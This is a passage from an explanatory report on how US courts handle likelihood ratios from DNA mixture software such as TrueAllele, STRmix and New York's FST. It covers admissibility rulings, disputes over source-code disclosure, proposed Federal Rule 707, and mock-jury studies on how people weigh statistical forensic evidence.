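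Curiel relied on studies of how well analysts count the people in a sample. In one that pooled work from 31 laboratories, they miscounted 64% of the five-person samples and all of the six-person ones, always by counting too few people. How often a count of five is wrong also depends on how common six-person samples are. Analysts got about 66 of the study's 182 five-person samples right. If they counted five people in most of its 65 six-person samples, a count of five was wrong about as often as it was right. Nobody knows the proportions of five- and six-person samples among guns found in cars, but Curiel had specific reasons to suspect this sample.

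As a fallback, the government argued that assuming five contributors was acceptable even if there were six. In the studies it cited, counting too few contributors tended to lower the ratio for true contributors. In the laboratory's own tests, the highest ratio an undercount had given a non-contributor was 539, about a millionth of Ortiz's. Curiel answered that nobody had tested undercounting with six-person mixtures, and that the laboratory did not analyze them as five-person mixtures. In an earlier case, *Williams*, raising the assumed number of contributors from four to five had substantially lowered the ratio.

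Curiel also refused to treat the ratio's size as evidence that it was reliable, because *Daubert* directs judges to look at the method and not its conclusions. Bove, by contrast, counted the 1 in 146 trillion figure in TrueAllele's favour, and that figure depends on the size of Anderson's ratio.

The government had a better argument than extrapolating from small mixtures. The averaging argument that limits the error rate for Anderson's ratio holds whatever number of contributors the analyst enters, so even with the wrong count, an unrelated stranger would reach a ratio of 542 million less than once in 542 million times. This limit follows from how the program calculates the ratio, so it does not depend on the result in Ortiz's case. It does not cover relatives of a true contributor, nor does it make 542 million the right measure of the evidence. But the miscount seems a weaker reason to exclude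 the evidence than Curiel thought.

Curiel had a separate ground, Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence when the risk of unfair prejudice or of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. Neither expert had accounted for the mother and daughter, so jurors would have had to guess what difference they made. Curiel also expected that jurors who decided there were six contributors would still find it hard to disregard the ratio. Experiments can test that prediction.

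In *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*, a case in the Eastern District of New York, a laboratory tested DNA from a comforter that six biological relatives had used. The judge excluded the results in March 2025. According to a summary by Hausman, Pollock and colleagues for a national association of defence lawyers, the judge found that the testing was unusually complex, that the laboratory's capabilities had gaps, and that the government had not given the laboratory necessary facts. The judge also found the evidence irrelevant, because nobody disputed that DNA from Johnston and two other people, Monica and Doe, was on their own comforter. The government wanted to use the results to support an allegation of assault, which is a question about activity rather than the source of the DNA.

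The government appealed, and the appeal appears to be pending. Hausman, Pollock and colleagues (2025), in *Brief of Amici Curiae The Legal Aid Society*, urge the Second Circuit to uphold the exclusion. They argue that the analyst chose propositions that ignored how few people were likely to have touched the comforter, and they raise the familiar problem of high ratios for relatives. The Second Circuit may be wary of strict trial judges, though. In July 2026, in a case about acetaminophen in pregnancy, it told judges to "strike a middle-ground" when they examine expert opinions, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Rutledge v. Walgreen*.

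The other ruling that defendants cite, the Ninth Circuit's *Russell* (2024), is narrower than it may look. The trial judge had admitted STRmix evidence without a *Daubert* hearing, and the appeals court held that this error was not harmless. The court relied largely on a 2021 draft report by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which expressed concern about a lack of "established and accepted criteria" for complex mixtures with little DNA. NIST's final report, published in December 2024, after the ruling, omitted that passage but kept the finding that there was too little public data for outsiders to assess the programs independently.

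Bove set *Russell* aside, citing the deletion and the missing hearing, and wrote that courts do not require further external review once a method has peer review and general acceptance. That is a fair account of the legal standard, but the passage that NIST kept matters more as evidence, because the company's founder was an author on seven of the eight peer-reviewed TrueAllele studies.

Ortiz and Johnston won by attacking what the laboratory did with a particular sample, while Anderson's broader attack on the software failed. The 2023 amendment, which came after *Gissantaner*, should help the narrower kind of challenge, because its drafting committee criticised courts for treating the application of a method as a question for jurors.

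### What the challenger can be given

A defendant who wants to show that a program went wrong needs something to examine. In Anderson's case, the defence received the mathematical procedure (algorithm), the results and a log of changes to the code. The government also offered access to a computer running TrueAllele, with the DNA profiles from the case and about 27,000 others from a university research laboratory. In a 2023 declaration in another case, Cybergenetics described giving defence lawyers a 159-page packet of data and calculations and a disc with 4 gigabytes of material. TrueAllele's results in that case favoured the defendant.

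| Material | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Case file and raw data | Wrong contributor counts, doubtful peaks, poorly chosen propositions | Faults inside the program |
| Validation studies | Error rates for the kinds of sample tested | Untested kinds of sample, and later versions of the program |
| Running copy | How the result shifts when the inputs change | Rare faults that no test happens to trigger |
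| Change log | Bugs that the developer found and fixed | Bugs that nobody has found |
| Source code | Undisclosed steps, and differences between the code and the published method | How much a fault matters, unless someone also runs the program |

A running copy is valuable, but testing it could easily miss a fault that appears only when several unusual conditions coincide. Even if the defence had run 27,000 tests without a false match, it could have concluded with 95% confidence only that false matches happen less than about once in 9,000 such tests.

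Cybergenetics also ran the data through five programs made by others, and all gave ratios similar to TrueAllele's. This is good evidence against a gross coding error, because separate teams are unlikely to make the same one. (Programs do sometimes disagree, as two did in New York's Hillary case.) The agreement is weaker evidence that anything the programs share, including the data files, is correct.

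### The undisclosed function in New York's program

The best-known example of what code review can find is the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's medical examiner built and used in criminal cases. In 2016 a federal judge in Manhattan ordered the laboratory to let the defence in Kevin Johnson's case examine the code. The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, found an undisclosed function that removed a locus from the calculation when the alleles detected there had a combined population frequency of at least 97%. The laboratory appears to have added the function after validating the program.

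A locus where nearly everyone fits can still provide a lot of information about the few people who don't, though it may have been dropped because it was thought to provide little. If the detected alleles make up 97% of the alleles in the population, about 94% of people (0.97 × 0.97) have only detected alleles. The other 6% have at least one allele that is missing from the sample, which counts in their favour. If the ratio for such a person at that locus is 0.05, dropping the locus makes their overall ratio 20 times higher.

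Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, measured the function's effect using the samples from FST's validation study. The function affected 104 of 439 samples, or 24%, and shifted results towards including people whose DNA was not there. A program can therefore pass validation and still depart from its published description in a way that matters to defendants, though this does not show that a court convicted anyone wrongly because of the function.

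The Second Circuit nonetheless upheld the use of FST evidence in *Jones*, according to Patterson Belknap's *Second Circuit OKs Use of Now-Defunct DNA Testing Method*. The trial judge had admitted the evidence because the program had been validated and complied with the working group's guidelines. The appeals court asked only whether that decision was "manifestly erroneous", and left the defendant's criticisms of the method to cross-examination.

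### The dispute over source code

New Jersey's appeals court ordered disclosure in *State v. Pickett* (2021), a murder case in which TrueAllele had linked Corey Pickett to a gun and a ski mask. Its maker, Cybergenetics, had offered to let the defence inspect the code, but on terms the defence considered unworkable. The court held that Pickett was entitled to the code and related development records before the trial judge ruled on reliability, under an order protecting the company's secrets. It told judges to consider whether the defence has a rational basis for its request, how specific the request is, how the court can safeguard the company's property, and anything else particular to the case.

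A year later, New York's highest court upheld John Wakefield's murder conviction in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). The trial court had refused access to TrueAllele's code and found the program generally accepted. Wakefield also argued that the code was in effect his accuser and that he had a constitutional right to confront it. The court disagreed, noting that the program's developer had testified. Judge Rivera agreed that the conviction should stand but objected to relying so heavily on the developer's own validation while withholding the code.

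The rulings differ partly in their timing. Pickett asked for the code before trial, to prepare for a hearing on reliability. Wakefield appealed after he was convicted, and the court was reviewing whether the trial judge had acted within a wide range of permissible decisions.

Bove sided with *Wakefield*, reasoning that the purpose of the code is to carry out an algorithm, and that the defence had the algorithm and could test the program's output. A defence expert testified that software averages six errors per thousand lines, which would imply roughly 1,000 errors in TrueAllele if it has about 170,000 lines, as its founder has said. But the defence could not point to one that affected a likelihood ratio. One of its experts had seen TrueAllele's code under a protective order in an earlier case, *Ellis*, but identified no specific problem at Anderson's hearing. Bove refused to authorise what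 the opinion calls "a fishing expedition".

There are practical objections to disclosure too. The founder has estimated that reading all the code at ten lines an hour would take more than eight person-years. Companies also say competitors could copy the code, and that without secrecy they would have less reason to develop such programs.

Each of these points has a reply. An average error rate can't show that a particular program is wrong, but the defence can hardly connect that rate to specific lines it isn't allowed to read. The expert from *Ellis* had reviewed the code under restrictions on what could be revealed, and testified to wanting more access than the order in that case allowed, though Bove noted that Anderson never asked the court in *Ellis* to relax the restrictions. Protective orders, which courts used in both *Ellis* and *Pickett*, address much of the worry about competitors.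 A reviewer can go to the parts of the code that decide which data the program keeps, where the FST function was, without reading every line.

The FST case also suggests that Bove was wrong to treat a running copy as a substitute for the code. Adams found the function by reading the code, which showed where a test was needed, and Matthews and colleagues then ran the program to measure its effect. Reading alone would not have shown the size of the effect, and a challenger with only a running copy would have had to notice small shifts in some of the ratios and guess the cause.

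Full access also does not guarantee that a challenge will succeed. Gissantaner's lawyers did not complain on appeal about their access to STRmix's code, and Sutton noted that they had not yet used it to undermine the program in general. The better argument for disclosure is that it does little harm once a protective order is in place, and that an undisclosed function can affect hundreds of cases before anyone examines it.

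### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 governs witnesses, so if a party offers a program's output without an expert, a judge may have only the rules on relevance and authentication to apply, and those are easier to satisfy. In August 2025 the committee that drafts federal evidence rules published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. If a party offered machine-generated evidence without an expert, and Rule 702 would apply to the same evidence from a witness, the judge could admit it only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The proposal exempted simple scientific instruments.

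The rule would have changed nothing for Anderson, because the prosecutors had an expert. It would have mattered more for a company that wanted, for example, to submit an AI system's estimate of damages through an employee who could not explain how the system worked.

Some critics thought the rule unnecessary because judges could already demand an expert. Others feared it would seem to approve of machine evidence with no witness to cross-examine. An opponent can question an analyst about the number of contributors, as Ortiz's lawyers did at length, but cannot question a printout. Critics also objected that the proposal did not settle which instruments count as simple. The objection about cross-examination has force, although the proposal would not have made any evidence easier to admit than it is now. A party without an expert would have had to prove in some other way that the method was reliable,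 and it is hard to see how a party could do that in a dispute like Anderson's.

In May and June 2026 the rule-makers decided not to advance proposed Rule 707, with a conference set for October 15. Whatever came of that conference, the rule can't be in force in December 2026, because a new federal rule must go through the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court and then wait at least seven months while Congress can block it. For now, when a party offers a program's output without an expert, a federal judge has to rely on the existing rules, and can insist on an expert if the output amounts to an expert opinion.

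## Choosing how to state the number

Once a judge has admitted a disputed number, an expert has to put it into words for the jury, and listeners often misunderstand what the expert claimed, as Judge Neff did in Gissantaner's case. Psychologists have tested different wordings on mock jurors since the 1980s. No wording has proved clearly best, and each tends to cause its own mistakes. The experiments are also the best evidence on whether people who discount a number misunderstand it or distrust it.

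### Four ways to state the same strength

Suppose a clean DNA sample matches the suspect, and one person in 1,000 has that profile. An expert could state the strength of this evidence in several ways.

| Format | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | The results are 1,000 times more probable if the DNA is the suspect's than if it is a stranger's | Names both hypotheses and works for mixtures | Listeners may take it as odds on the suspect |
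| Random match probability | One person in 1,000 would match | Easy to picture | Does not work for most mixtures |
| Words | The results strongly support the view that the DNA is the suspect's, not a stranger's | No arithmetic | Vague, and weak wording can backfire |
| Past record | In 1,000 tests on samples from two different people, the method reported one match | Can include human mistakes | Describes the method, not this sample |

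Most forensic statisticians favour the likelihood ratio, which leaves the prior odds to the jury. A random match probability can replace it only when the true source would be certain to match, so it cannot be used for a mixture like the one on Anderson's gun.

People often find frequencies easier to reason with than probabilities, which favours the random match probability, but with that measure a smaller number means stronger evidence. In one study that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, 18% of the people who compared two of these figures thought 1 in 100,000 was stronger than 1 in 10 million. Koehler and colleagues, cited in Thompson and Newman's *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics* (2015), found that people give a match less weight when the wording makes it easier to imagine someone else matching. "One in a million" sounds damning, but it means that more than 300 other people in the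 United States would match.

Experts who use words instead of a number usually take them from a scale. On a typical scale, a ratio between 2 and 10 is "weak" support, and the labels rise through "moderate", "moderately strong", "strong" and "very strong" to "extremely strong" at 1 million. Anderson's 11.5 trillion would get the same label as a ratio of 1 million. Morrison and colleagues object that the boundaries are arbitrary, and that "strong support" is not a likelihood ratio because it doesn't compare how probable the evidence is under two hypotheses. An expert could say that the results are "much more probable" under one hypothesis than under the other, but none of the studies Morrison and colleagues reviewed tested that wording.

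Describing a probability in words helps in fields that lack the data to calculate a number. An expert who invents a number instead may be far off. When Martire and colleagues asked handwriting examiners how common certain features were, the examiners' estimates differed from the true frequency by 20 percentage points on average.

### How much weight people give the number

Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers published from 1996 to 2025 in which researchers gave participants numerical likelihood ratios. Nearly all the experiments used written testimony, and they collected answers from individuals rather than deliberating juries.

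Nine of the papers compared the weight people gave the evidence with the weight Bayes' theorem requires, and people almost always gave it much less. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 million often had a median effective ratio below 10, whether the expert expressed its strength as a likelihood ratio, a random match probability or words. A juror with prior odds of 1,000 to 1 against a hypothesis should end at 1,000 to 1 in favour after hearing evidence with a ratio of 1 million. With an effective ratio of 10, the same juror ends at 100 to 1 against.

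People underweighted small ratios somewhat less than large ones. Nance and Morris presented a ratio of 25 and found median effective ratios between 4.5 and 9. A chart that converted prior probabilities into posterior ones did not help; the medians with it were between 4.1 and 5.4.

People usually gave stronger evidence more weight than weaker evidence. But most of the studies compared only two ratios, and those that compared more found that the weight did not always rise with the ratio. In one experiment, Martire and colleagues gave participants ratios of 4.5, 450 or 495,000. The effective ratio was higher at 450 than at 4.5, but no higher at 495,000. In another, with ratios from 5 to 550,000, average answers were about the same at 5 and 55, rose at 550, and stayed about the same at 5,500 and 550,000.

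Morrison and colleagues suggest that people's response to likelihood ratios may change in a single step, somewhere between 100 and 450, and that people hardly distinguish between ratios on the same side of it. If so, jurors would hear only "low" or "high", and a ratio in the trillions would persuade them no more than one in the thousands. The paper offers this as a hypothesis to test, and there is little evidence for the step's exact location. In an early study by Koehler, people did not respond differently to 100 and 1,000, even though the proposed step lies between them.

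### DNA against shoeprints

Thompson and Newman compared formats in an online study of 541 American adults. Participants read about Brian Kelly, whom police suspected of sexually assaulting a woman in her home. Someone had seen Kelly near the scene, but the victim could not identify him, he did not fit her first description of the attacker, and he had a seemingly credible alibi. Depending on the version, the attacker had left either DNA on a bathroom tap or a shoeprint on a freshly waxed floor.

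Participants first read that the laboratory's test was inconclusive, then gave a verdict and estimated the chances of guilt. Next they read that the test had instead linked Kelly to the scene, and answered again. The expert put the strength of the link at either 100 or 1 million, expressed as a likelihood ratio, a random match probability or words ("moderate" or "very strong" support). The expert conceded that the figure accounted only for coincidence, not laboratory error or planted evidence.

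3.6% of participants voted to convict after an inconclusive test. When the test was incriminating, 24.1% voted to convict on DNA evidence and 9.9% on shoeprint evidence, although the expert used the same figures for both. Raising the strength of the evidence from 100 to 1 million led to more votes to convict only when the expert gave a random match probability.

The way people recorded their estimates greatly affected the results. About half chose from 17 options running from "impossible" to "certain", with the odds changing roughly tenfold at each step. They moved up about two steps for DNA and one for a shoeprint, or effective ratios of about 100 and 10. The others typed how many times more likely Kelly was to be guilty than not guilty, or the reverse. Most typed one or two digits, and their median effective ratio was 1.5.

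Thompson and Newman then checked whether participants' answers were consistent with their own doubts. They asked each participant how likely it was that an innocent man would be incriminated by coincidence, a laboratory error or a frame-up. They combined the three estimates using the error-ceiling formula with an added term for planted evidence, which gave the ratio each participant should have used if those estimates were right.

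For DNA, people who used the list moved about a third of a step less than their own doubts justified, a factor of about two, and a gap that small could be chance. For shoeprints, they fell short by about one and a half steps, a factor of about 30. People who typed odds were much further off, with a median effective ratio of 1.5 when their doubts justified about 98.

Thompson and Newman suspect that people also judge a type of evidence by its general credibility, apart from the chance of error. Television dramas and news of exonerations have given DNA a reputation that shoeprints lack. This guess would explain the results, but the experiment did not measure credibility.

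The doubts were not always logical. People thought a laboratory error or a frame-up was less likely when the expert reported a larger ratio, even though the expert had said that the ratio accounted for neither.

### When weak support counts against the side it supports

A likelihood ratio of 4.5 should make a juror somewhat more confident in the hypothesis it favours. In Martire and colleagues' experiment, people who read that number became slightly more confident that the defendant was guilty, but those who read the verbal equivalent, "weak or limited" support, became less confident. According to the National Association of Science Writers' *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*, over half of the participants showed this weak-evidence effect.

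In a second study, Martire and colleagues counted how many people moved in the wrong direction with each format:

| Format | Share showing the weak-evidence effect |
|---|---|
| Words alone | 64% |
| A mark on a line between the two hypotheses | 38% |
| Words plus the whole scale with its numbers | 32% |
| Likelihood ratio | 13% |

Some of the 13% may just have answered carelessly. In the Kelly case, 3.7% of participants lowered their estimate of guilt even after "very strong" evidence against Kelly.

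The reaction to words is understandable, because a juror who hears a prosecution expert offer only "weak" support may assume that a guilty person would have left a clearer trace. But a properly calculated likelihood ratio already accounts for this. If guilty people usually produced much stronger matches and innocent people often produced weak ones, a weak match would have a ratio below 1, and the expert would have to report support for the defence.

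The effect also seems lopsided, since Martire and colleagues did not find that the typical participant moved towards guilt when the expert described weak support for the defendant's side. An expert with modest incriminating evidence should therefore give the number. An expert who has to use words should show the whole scale, because showing it halved the effect.

### Explaining the ratio on video

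Explaining what the ratio means is the obvious remedy for low weights and logical mistakes, but few researchers had tested it. Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, showed participants a video of an expert testifying about whether a suspect was the speaker on a recording. The expert reported a likelihood ratio of 30 or 3,000 and, for some participants, explained what the ratio means and how to combine it with prior odds. Participants gave their odds before and after the testimony.

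Someone who starts at even odds and ends at the expert's ratio may have applied Bayes' theorem correctly or committed the prosecutor's fallacy, because both lead to the same answer. Morrison and colleagues leave these people out and report the following:

| Answer | With explanation (232 people) | Without explanation (272 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched Bayes' theorem | 7 (3.0%) | 2 (0.74%) |
| Matched the prosecutor's fallacy | 31 (13%) | 47 (17%) |

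Both differences favour the explanation but are small enough to be due to chance. In each group, more than four people in five did neither, and most participants gave the ratio less weight than its face value.

The explanation may have been poor. Its worked examples used a ratio of 4 instead of the one in the case, and the first began with even prior odds, where the fallacy gives the right answer. Thompson and colleagues suggest using the actual ratio and avoiding even prior odds. The result is therefore some evidence against this explanation, and weaker evidence against explaining ratios in general.

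The 3% figure also understates how many people understood. A participant who grasped the arithmetic but doubted the expert would have given the ratio less weight and so failed the test. Morrison and colleagues recommend asking people both what odds they now believe and what the odds would be if they took the expert's ratio at face value.

### How often people commit the prosecutor's fallacy

Published rates of the fallacy range from 2% to 93%, mostly because researchers have measured different things. Some infer it from the probability or odds that people give. Others, including Taroni and Aitken and a team led by Bali, show people a statement that contains the fallacy and ask whether it is correct. Morrison and colleagues have compiled the results.

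| Study | Task | Rate of the fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Nance and Morris | Estimate the probability of guilt | 2% with a random match probability, 8% with a likelihood ratio |
| Thompson and colleagues, video | Give odds on whose voice it was | 13% with an explanation, 17% without |
| Taroni and Aitken | Judge statements from real cases | 15% of criminal justice professionals, 32% of forensic science students, 69% of forensic medicine students |
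| Thompson and Newman | Judge two paraphrases of the testimony | 86% with a likelihood ratio, 78% with a random match probability, 26% with words |
| Bali and colleagues | Judge one statement | 93% with a likelihood ratio, 74% with a random match probability, 84% with words |

People who judge statements seem to accept whatever sounds like the testimony. One of Thompson and Newman's false paraphrases said it was so many times more likely that the DNA came from Kelly than from a random person. Of the people who had heard a likelihood ratio, 91% accepted it, compared with 57% of those who had heard a random match probability. The random match probability group was more likely than the likelihood ratio group to accept the other paraphrase, which said there was only one chance in so many that the DNA came from anyone else. Neither paraphrase resembled the verbal testimony, which may be why the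 acceptance rate for words was so low. Bali and colleagues' 84% suggests that words don't reliably prevent misunderstanding.

The lower rates are better estimates of how often people make the mistake unprompted. The higher rates show how often people fail to notice it when somebody else makes it, which often happens in trials. Lawyers summarise the expert's evidence in closing arguments, so careful wording from the witness is not enough. Cuellar (2025), in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, therefore says that attorneys as well as examiners need to know how to avoid the fallacy.

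In an Australian murder case, *R v Keir*, the prosecution argued that bone fragments in the defendant's backyard came from his missing wife. An expert testified that the DNA result was 660,000 times more likely if the bone came from a child of her parents than if it came from a child of two random people. The judge told the jury that there was a 660,000 to 1 chance that the bones were hers, and that later sightings of her were therefore false. The sightings were evidence that she was alive, so the jury should have used them to set its prior odds. An appeals court ordered a new trial.

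In the Kelly case, participants who believed the false paraphrases voted to convict more often. Of those who accepted at least one paraphrase and made no other mistake, 32% voted to convict, compared with 15% of those who made no mistake. The rate was 3% among those who made only the opposite mistake, the "defence attorney's fallacy" of treating a match as nearly worthless because other people would match too. These figures don't prove that accepting the paraphrases caused the votes to convict, since someone already convinced of Kelly's guilt may be readier to accept a paraphrase that sounds incriminating.

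### A ratio against an alibi

If people defer to large numbers, a strong alibi should make little difference once they have heard one, as Ribeiro, Tangen and McKimmie (2020) predicted in *Does DNA evidence in the form of a likelihood ratio*. They ran two experiments, with 591 and 584 participants, almost all living in England. Everyone read about a murder in which police had recovered DNA from under the victim's fingernails. Some read that the DNA was 5,500 times more likely if it came from the suspect, or 5.5 million times in the second experiment. The others read that the analysis was still under way.

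Each participant also read one of six alibis. In the weakest, the suspect at first could not remember the evening and later claimed to have been out for a walk. In the strongest, he had been a groomsman at a wedding overseas, with border records and time-stamped photographs to prove it.

The prediction failed. People who received a ratio thought the suspect more likely to be guilty, but their estimates fell as the alibi got stronger, and more steeply than among people who received no ratio. Most of this difference came from the strongest alibi. People also thought a laboratory error more likely when the alibi was stronger, which is reasonable, since a man who was at a wedding abroad that night can't have left his DNA under the victim's fingernails.

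The second experiment used a ratio a thousand times larger than the first and produced much the same pattern. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that people are not sensitive to the size of the ratio. But people who allow for error shouldn't be very sensitive to it here. Someone who suspects that one match in 1,000 is false can reasonably treat a ratio of 5,500 as about 850 and a ratio of 5.5 million as about 1,000. That difference would hardly show on the participants' scale of 0 to 100.

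Ribeiro and colleagues had expected deference partly because an earlier experiment by Scurich and John suggested to them that DNA may convince people too easily. Participants read about a defendant and then learned that his DNA matched, with a random match probability of 1 in 200 million. When the other evidence was weak, the average estimate of guilt rose from 16% to 61%, and the share willing to convict from 3% to 27%.

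But going from 16% to 61% implies an effective ratio of about 8. That would be the right weight only if about one match in eight were false, or if there were a good chance that the defendant left the DNA innocently.

### The method's past record

In 2011 a private forensic company, LGC, reported that DNA in a sample from a rape victim in Manchester matched Adam Scott's. Scott said he had been at home in Plymouth, more than 300 kilometres away, and his phone records supported this. He spent five months in custody before an investigation found that LGC's staff had contaminated the sample with his DNA, which the company had from an unrelated incident. Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen (2022), in *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence*, use this case to argue that jurors should hear how often a method gets the answer right, since human error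 is far more likely than a chance match.

They tested the idea on 738 people, using a case about a fingerprint on a murder victim's windowsill. Some participants received one of five likelihood ratios, from 5 to 550,000. Others read that the examiner had declared a match, and that examiners had correctly judged a certain share of 200 test pairs. In the best record, examiners were right about 99 of 100 matching pairs and 99 of 100 non-matching pairs. In the other records, they were right 88%, 75%, 63% or 50% of the time.

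People's estimates that the print was the defendant's rose with the strength of the evidence in both groups, but nearly four times as steeply for the records as for the ratios. Their estimates of guilt rose clearly only for the records. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that jurors may understand and use a past record better than a likelihood ratio.

The comparison favours the records, though, because the two sets of strengths cover different ranges. An examiner who is right 50% of the time is guessing, so the match has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the examiner is right 99% of the time, the ratio is 99. Someone who started at even odds and reasoned perfectly would give estimates from 50% to 99% for the five records, but from 83% to nearly 100% for the five likelihood ratios. Even perfect reasoners would therefore look more sensitive to the records than to the ratios. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge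 that the two sets are not equivalent.

People may also have just repeated the percentage they read. In a second experiment, with 499 participants, those who read only that examiners were right 63% of the time put the chance that the print was the defendant's at 62.8% on average. That answer is correct only for someone whose prior odds were even, and giving it with lower prior odds is a form of the prosecutor's fallacy.

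The second experiment also combined the two formats. People given only a ratio of 5.5 million put the chance that the print was the defendant's at 84% on average. When people also read that examiners were right only 63% of the time, the average was 66%, about the same as for people who had read only the examiners' record. They were right to discount the ratio this heavily, because a method that calls 37 of every 100 non-matching pairs a match can't support a ratio in the millions.

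Morrison and colleagues object to pairing ratios with error rates of this kind. An examiner who says "match" or "no match" can make a wrong decision, but a program that reports a ratio of 3 or 3 million makes no yes-or-no decision. They prefer validation results that show how often the system gives misleading ratios and how large those ratios are. The Virginia study, for example, had only one false positive with a ratio above 1,000. A jury can understand that without any theory, but it would still need a separate figure for swapped or contaminated samples, like the one that put Scott in custody.

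### Whether low weights are an error

Some of the gap between a ratio of 1 million and an effective ratio below 10 comes from the way researchers asked, rather than from a failure of understanding. If people can answer only in whole percentages from 1 to 99, someone who starts at 50% can't show an effective ratio above 99, whatever the expert reports. Typed odds have no such cap, but people seldom type large numbers. The 17-option list may instead inflate the effective ratio. Morrison and colleagues suspect that people pick a position on the list without much regard to the numbers. If so, a list that ended at a billion would have produced larger effective ratios.

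Many studies also asked participants the wrong question. The expert's ratio concerned the source of the evidence, but seven of the papers that Morrison and colleagues reviewed asked about guilt. A juror might become certain that the DNA is the defendant's but think there is one chance in five that it got there innocently. That juror's odds on guilt would then be 4 to 1. If they were 1 to 10 before the testimony, the effective ratio would be 40, even if the expert reported a ratio of a trillion and the juror fully accepted it. In the fingerprint experiment, people who read a likelihood ratio put the chance that the print was the defendant's at 77% on average, and the chance of guilt at 64%.

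Reasonable doubts about the expert would also lower the weight people give the ratio. In the video experiment, participants who rated the testimony more highly, for instance as more credible or less biased, gave the ratio more weight. This is consistent with sensible discounting, but people who already found the ratio convincing may have rated the expert more generously for that reason.

Doubt can also explain the flat responses to large ratios. Someone who thinks one match in 100 is false should treat a ratio of 550 as about 85, 5,500 as about 98 and 550,000 as about 100, so their responses would level off without a step. But doubt doesn't explain the plateau below the proposed step, because someone with that doubt should still treat 5 as about 5 and 55 as about 35, and the people in that experiment gave nearly the same answers to both.

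The Kelly case is the best test because it allows a comparison between the weight people gave the evidence and the doubts they reported. When people assessed DNA evidence by choosing from a list of options, most of the discount was consistent with their doubts. The discount was much larger than their doubts could justify for shoeprint evidence, and for everyone who typed odds.

Whether underweighting is an error depends on how far people reduce the ratio and why. Reducing it from a million to a few hundred is often defensible, depending on the laboratory's real error rate. Reducing it to 2 or 3 is usually a mistake or an artefact of how the question was asked, unless the person seriously doubts the expert or thinks the DNA has an innocent explanation. The experiments give little support to the fear that jurors will treat a large ratio as settling the case, since even people who had read a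 ratio of 5.5 million responded to a good alibi.

The evidence favours giving a numerical ratio with both hypotheses spelled out, and saying plainly that the ratio is not the probability that the DNA is the defendant's. Words alone are a poor choice for modest evidence. A worked example should use the actual ratio and uneven prior odds. With a ratio of 1 million, the expert could say that if the other evidence made the odds 1 to 1,000, the DNA makes them 1,000 to 1, and that if they were 1 to 10 million, it makes them 1 to 10. The expert should then add how often tests have produced a ratio that high for people known not to have contributed DNA, and say that neither figure covers a mix-up or contamination. None of the experiments here tested all these elements together, so the evidence for this approach is evidence for its separate parts.

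## How juries respond when the number is challenged

In *Gissantaner* and *Anderson*, both appeals courts left the remaining doubts about the software to cross-examination. That makes sense only if cross-examination helps jurors tell a sound number from a flawed one. Suppose 60% of mock jurors convict on a DNA likelihood ratio, whether the laboratory was careful or careless. If cross-examination lowers the figure to 40% for both laboratories, it has made jurors more sceptical but no better at telling good evidence from bad. If it lowers the figure to 55% for the careful laboratory and 25% for the careless one, it has helped them tell the difference. Few experiments vary both the quality of the evidence and the challenge, which is necessary to separate these outcomes.

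Jurors rarely notice poor testimony without help. Cassidy Koolmees and colleagues had participants listen to a mock trial in which a forensic expert broke between none and five of the US Justice Department's guidelines on wording testimony. Springer, writing for the Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence, reports that guilty verdicts changed only when the expert broke four or five. Participants found the expert about equally credible regardless of how many guidelines the expert broke.

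### Cross-examination

*Statistics in the Jury Box* (Kaye, Hans and colleagues, 2007) reports an unusually realistic experiment with 480 people in Wilmington, Delaware, who had answered a jury summons but had not been needed for a trial. They watched a 70-minute video of a trial and then deliberated in 60 juries of eight. In the case, a masked man robbed a bank and threw away a sweatshirt with two hairs in the hood, and the defendant's mitochondrial DNA matched the hairs. This DNA passes from mother to child, so everyone in a maternal line shares it, and a match is much weaker evidence than a match to an ordinary DNA profile.

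An FBI analyst testified that 1 in 5,072 white men had a matching type, so the test excluded 99.98% of them. Under cross-examination, the analyst agreed that this left six white men in the area as possible sources. The defence also got a concession that the FBI's database was not a random sample.

Some jurors questioned the database during deliberations. One pointed out that the FBI might have collected every sample in San Francisco. Another objected that 5,000 people is "nothing" beside the population of the United States. The juror was right to worry about precision, although the size of the country hardly affects it. The figure of 1 in 5,072 apparently comes from adding the hairs themselves to a database of 5,071 men, none of whom matched exactly. Even if the database had been a random sample, the true frequency could easily have been as high as 1 in 1,700.

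Every jury also heard a defence expert, so the experiment can't show the effect of the cross-examination alone. CSAFE describes the results of cross-examining forensic experts as mixed. Written mock trials may also understate the effect of cross-examination. Rogers and Vanderplas (2023), in *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials*, suspected that some readers of their transcript did not know which questions were cross-examination or which side a witness was on.

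Cross-examination also depends on what the witness will concede. In a CSAFE article, Gregory Mitchell, a law professor who has tested the use of opposing experts, argues that they can give jurors information that is hard to obtain through cross-examination.

### Admitting an error rate

An expert can concede that the laboratory sometimes reports false matches. In a 1995 experiment summarised by Kaye and colleagues, Koehler and colleagues told mock jurors that the random match probability was 1 in a billion. Some jurors also learned that the laboratory's error rate was 2% or 0.1%, or received a combined figure. Those who heard only the match probability convicted twice as often. By the error-ceiling formula, an error rate of 2% cuts the usable likelihood ratio from a billion to about 50, and a rate of 0.1% cuts it to about 1,000. The jurors who knew about the errors were therefore right to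 be more cautious.

Schklar and Diamond (1999) tested whether people can combine a random match probability with a laboratory's false-positive rate. In one version of their case, the match probability was 1 in a billion and the false-positive rate was 2 in 100. In another version, they swapped the figures. The likelihood ratio is about 50 in both versions, because the larger probability limits it. Participants gave the evidence less weight than Bayes' theorem requires, even when they were told how to combine the figures. Nance and Morris (2005) also found that participants gave the evidence too little weight, using a match probability of 1 in 40,000, which some groups received along with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000.

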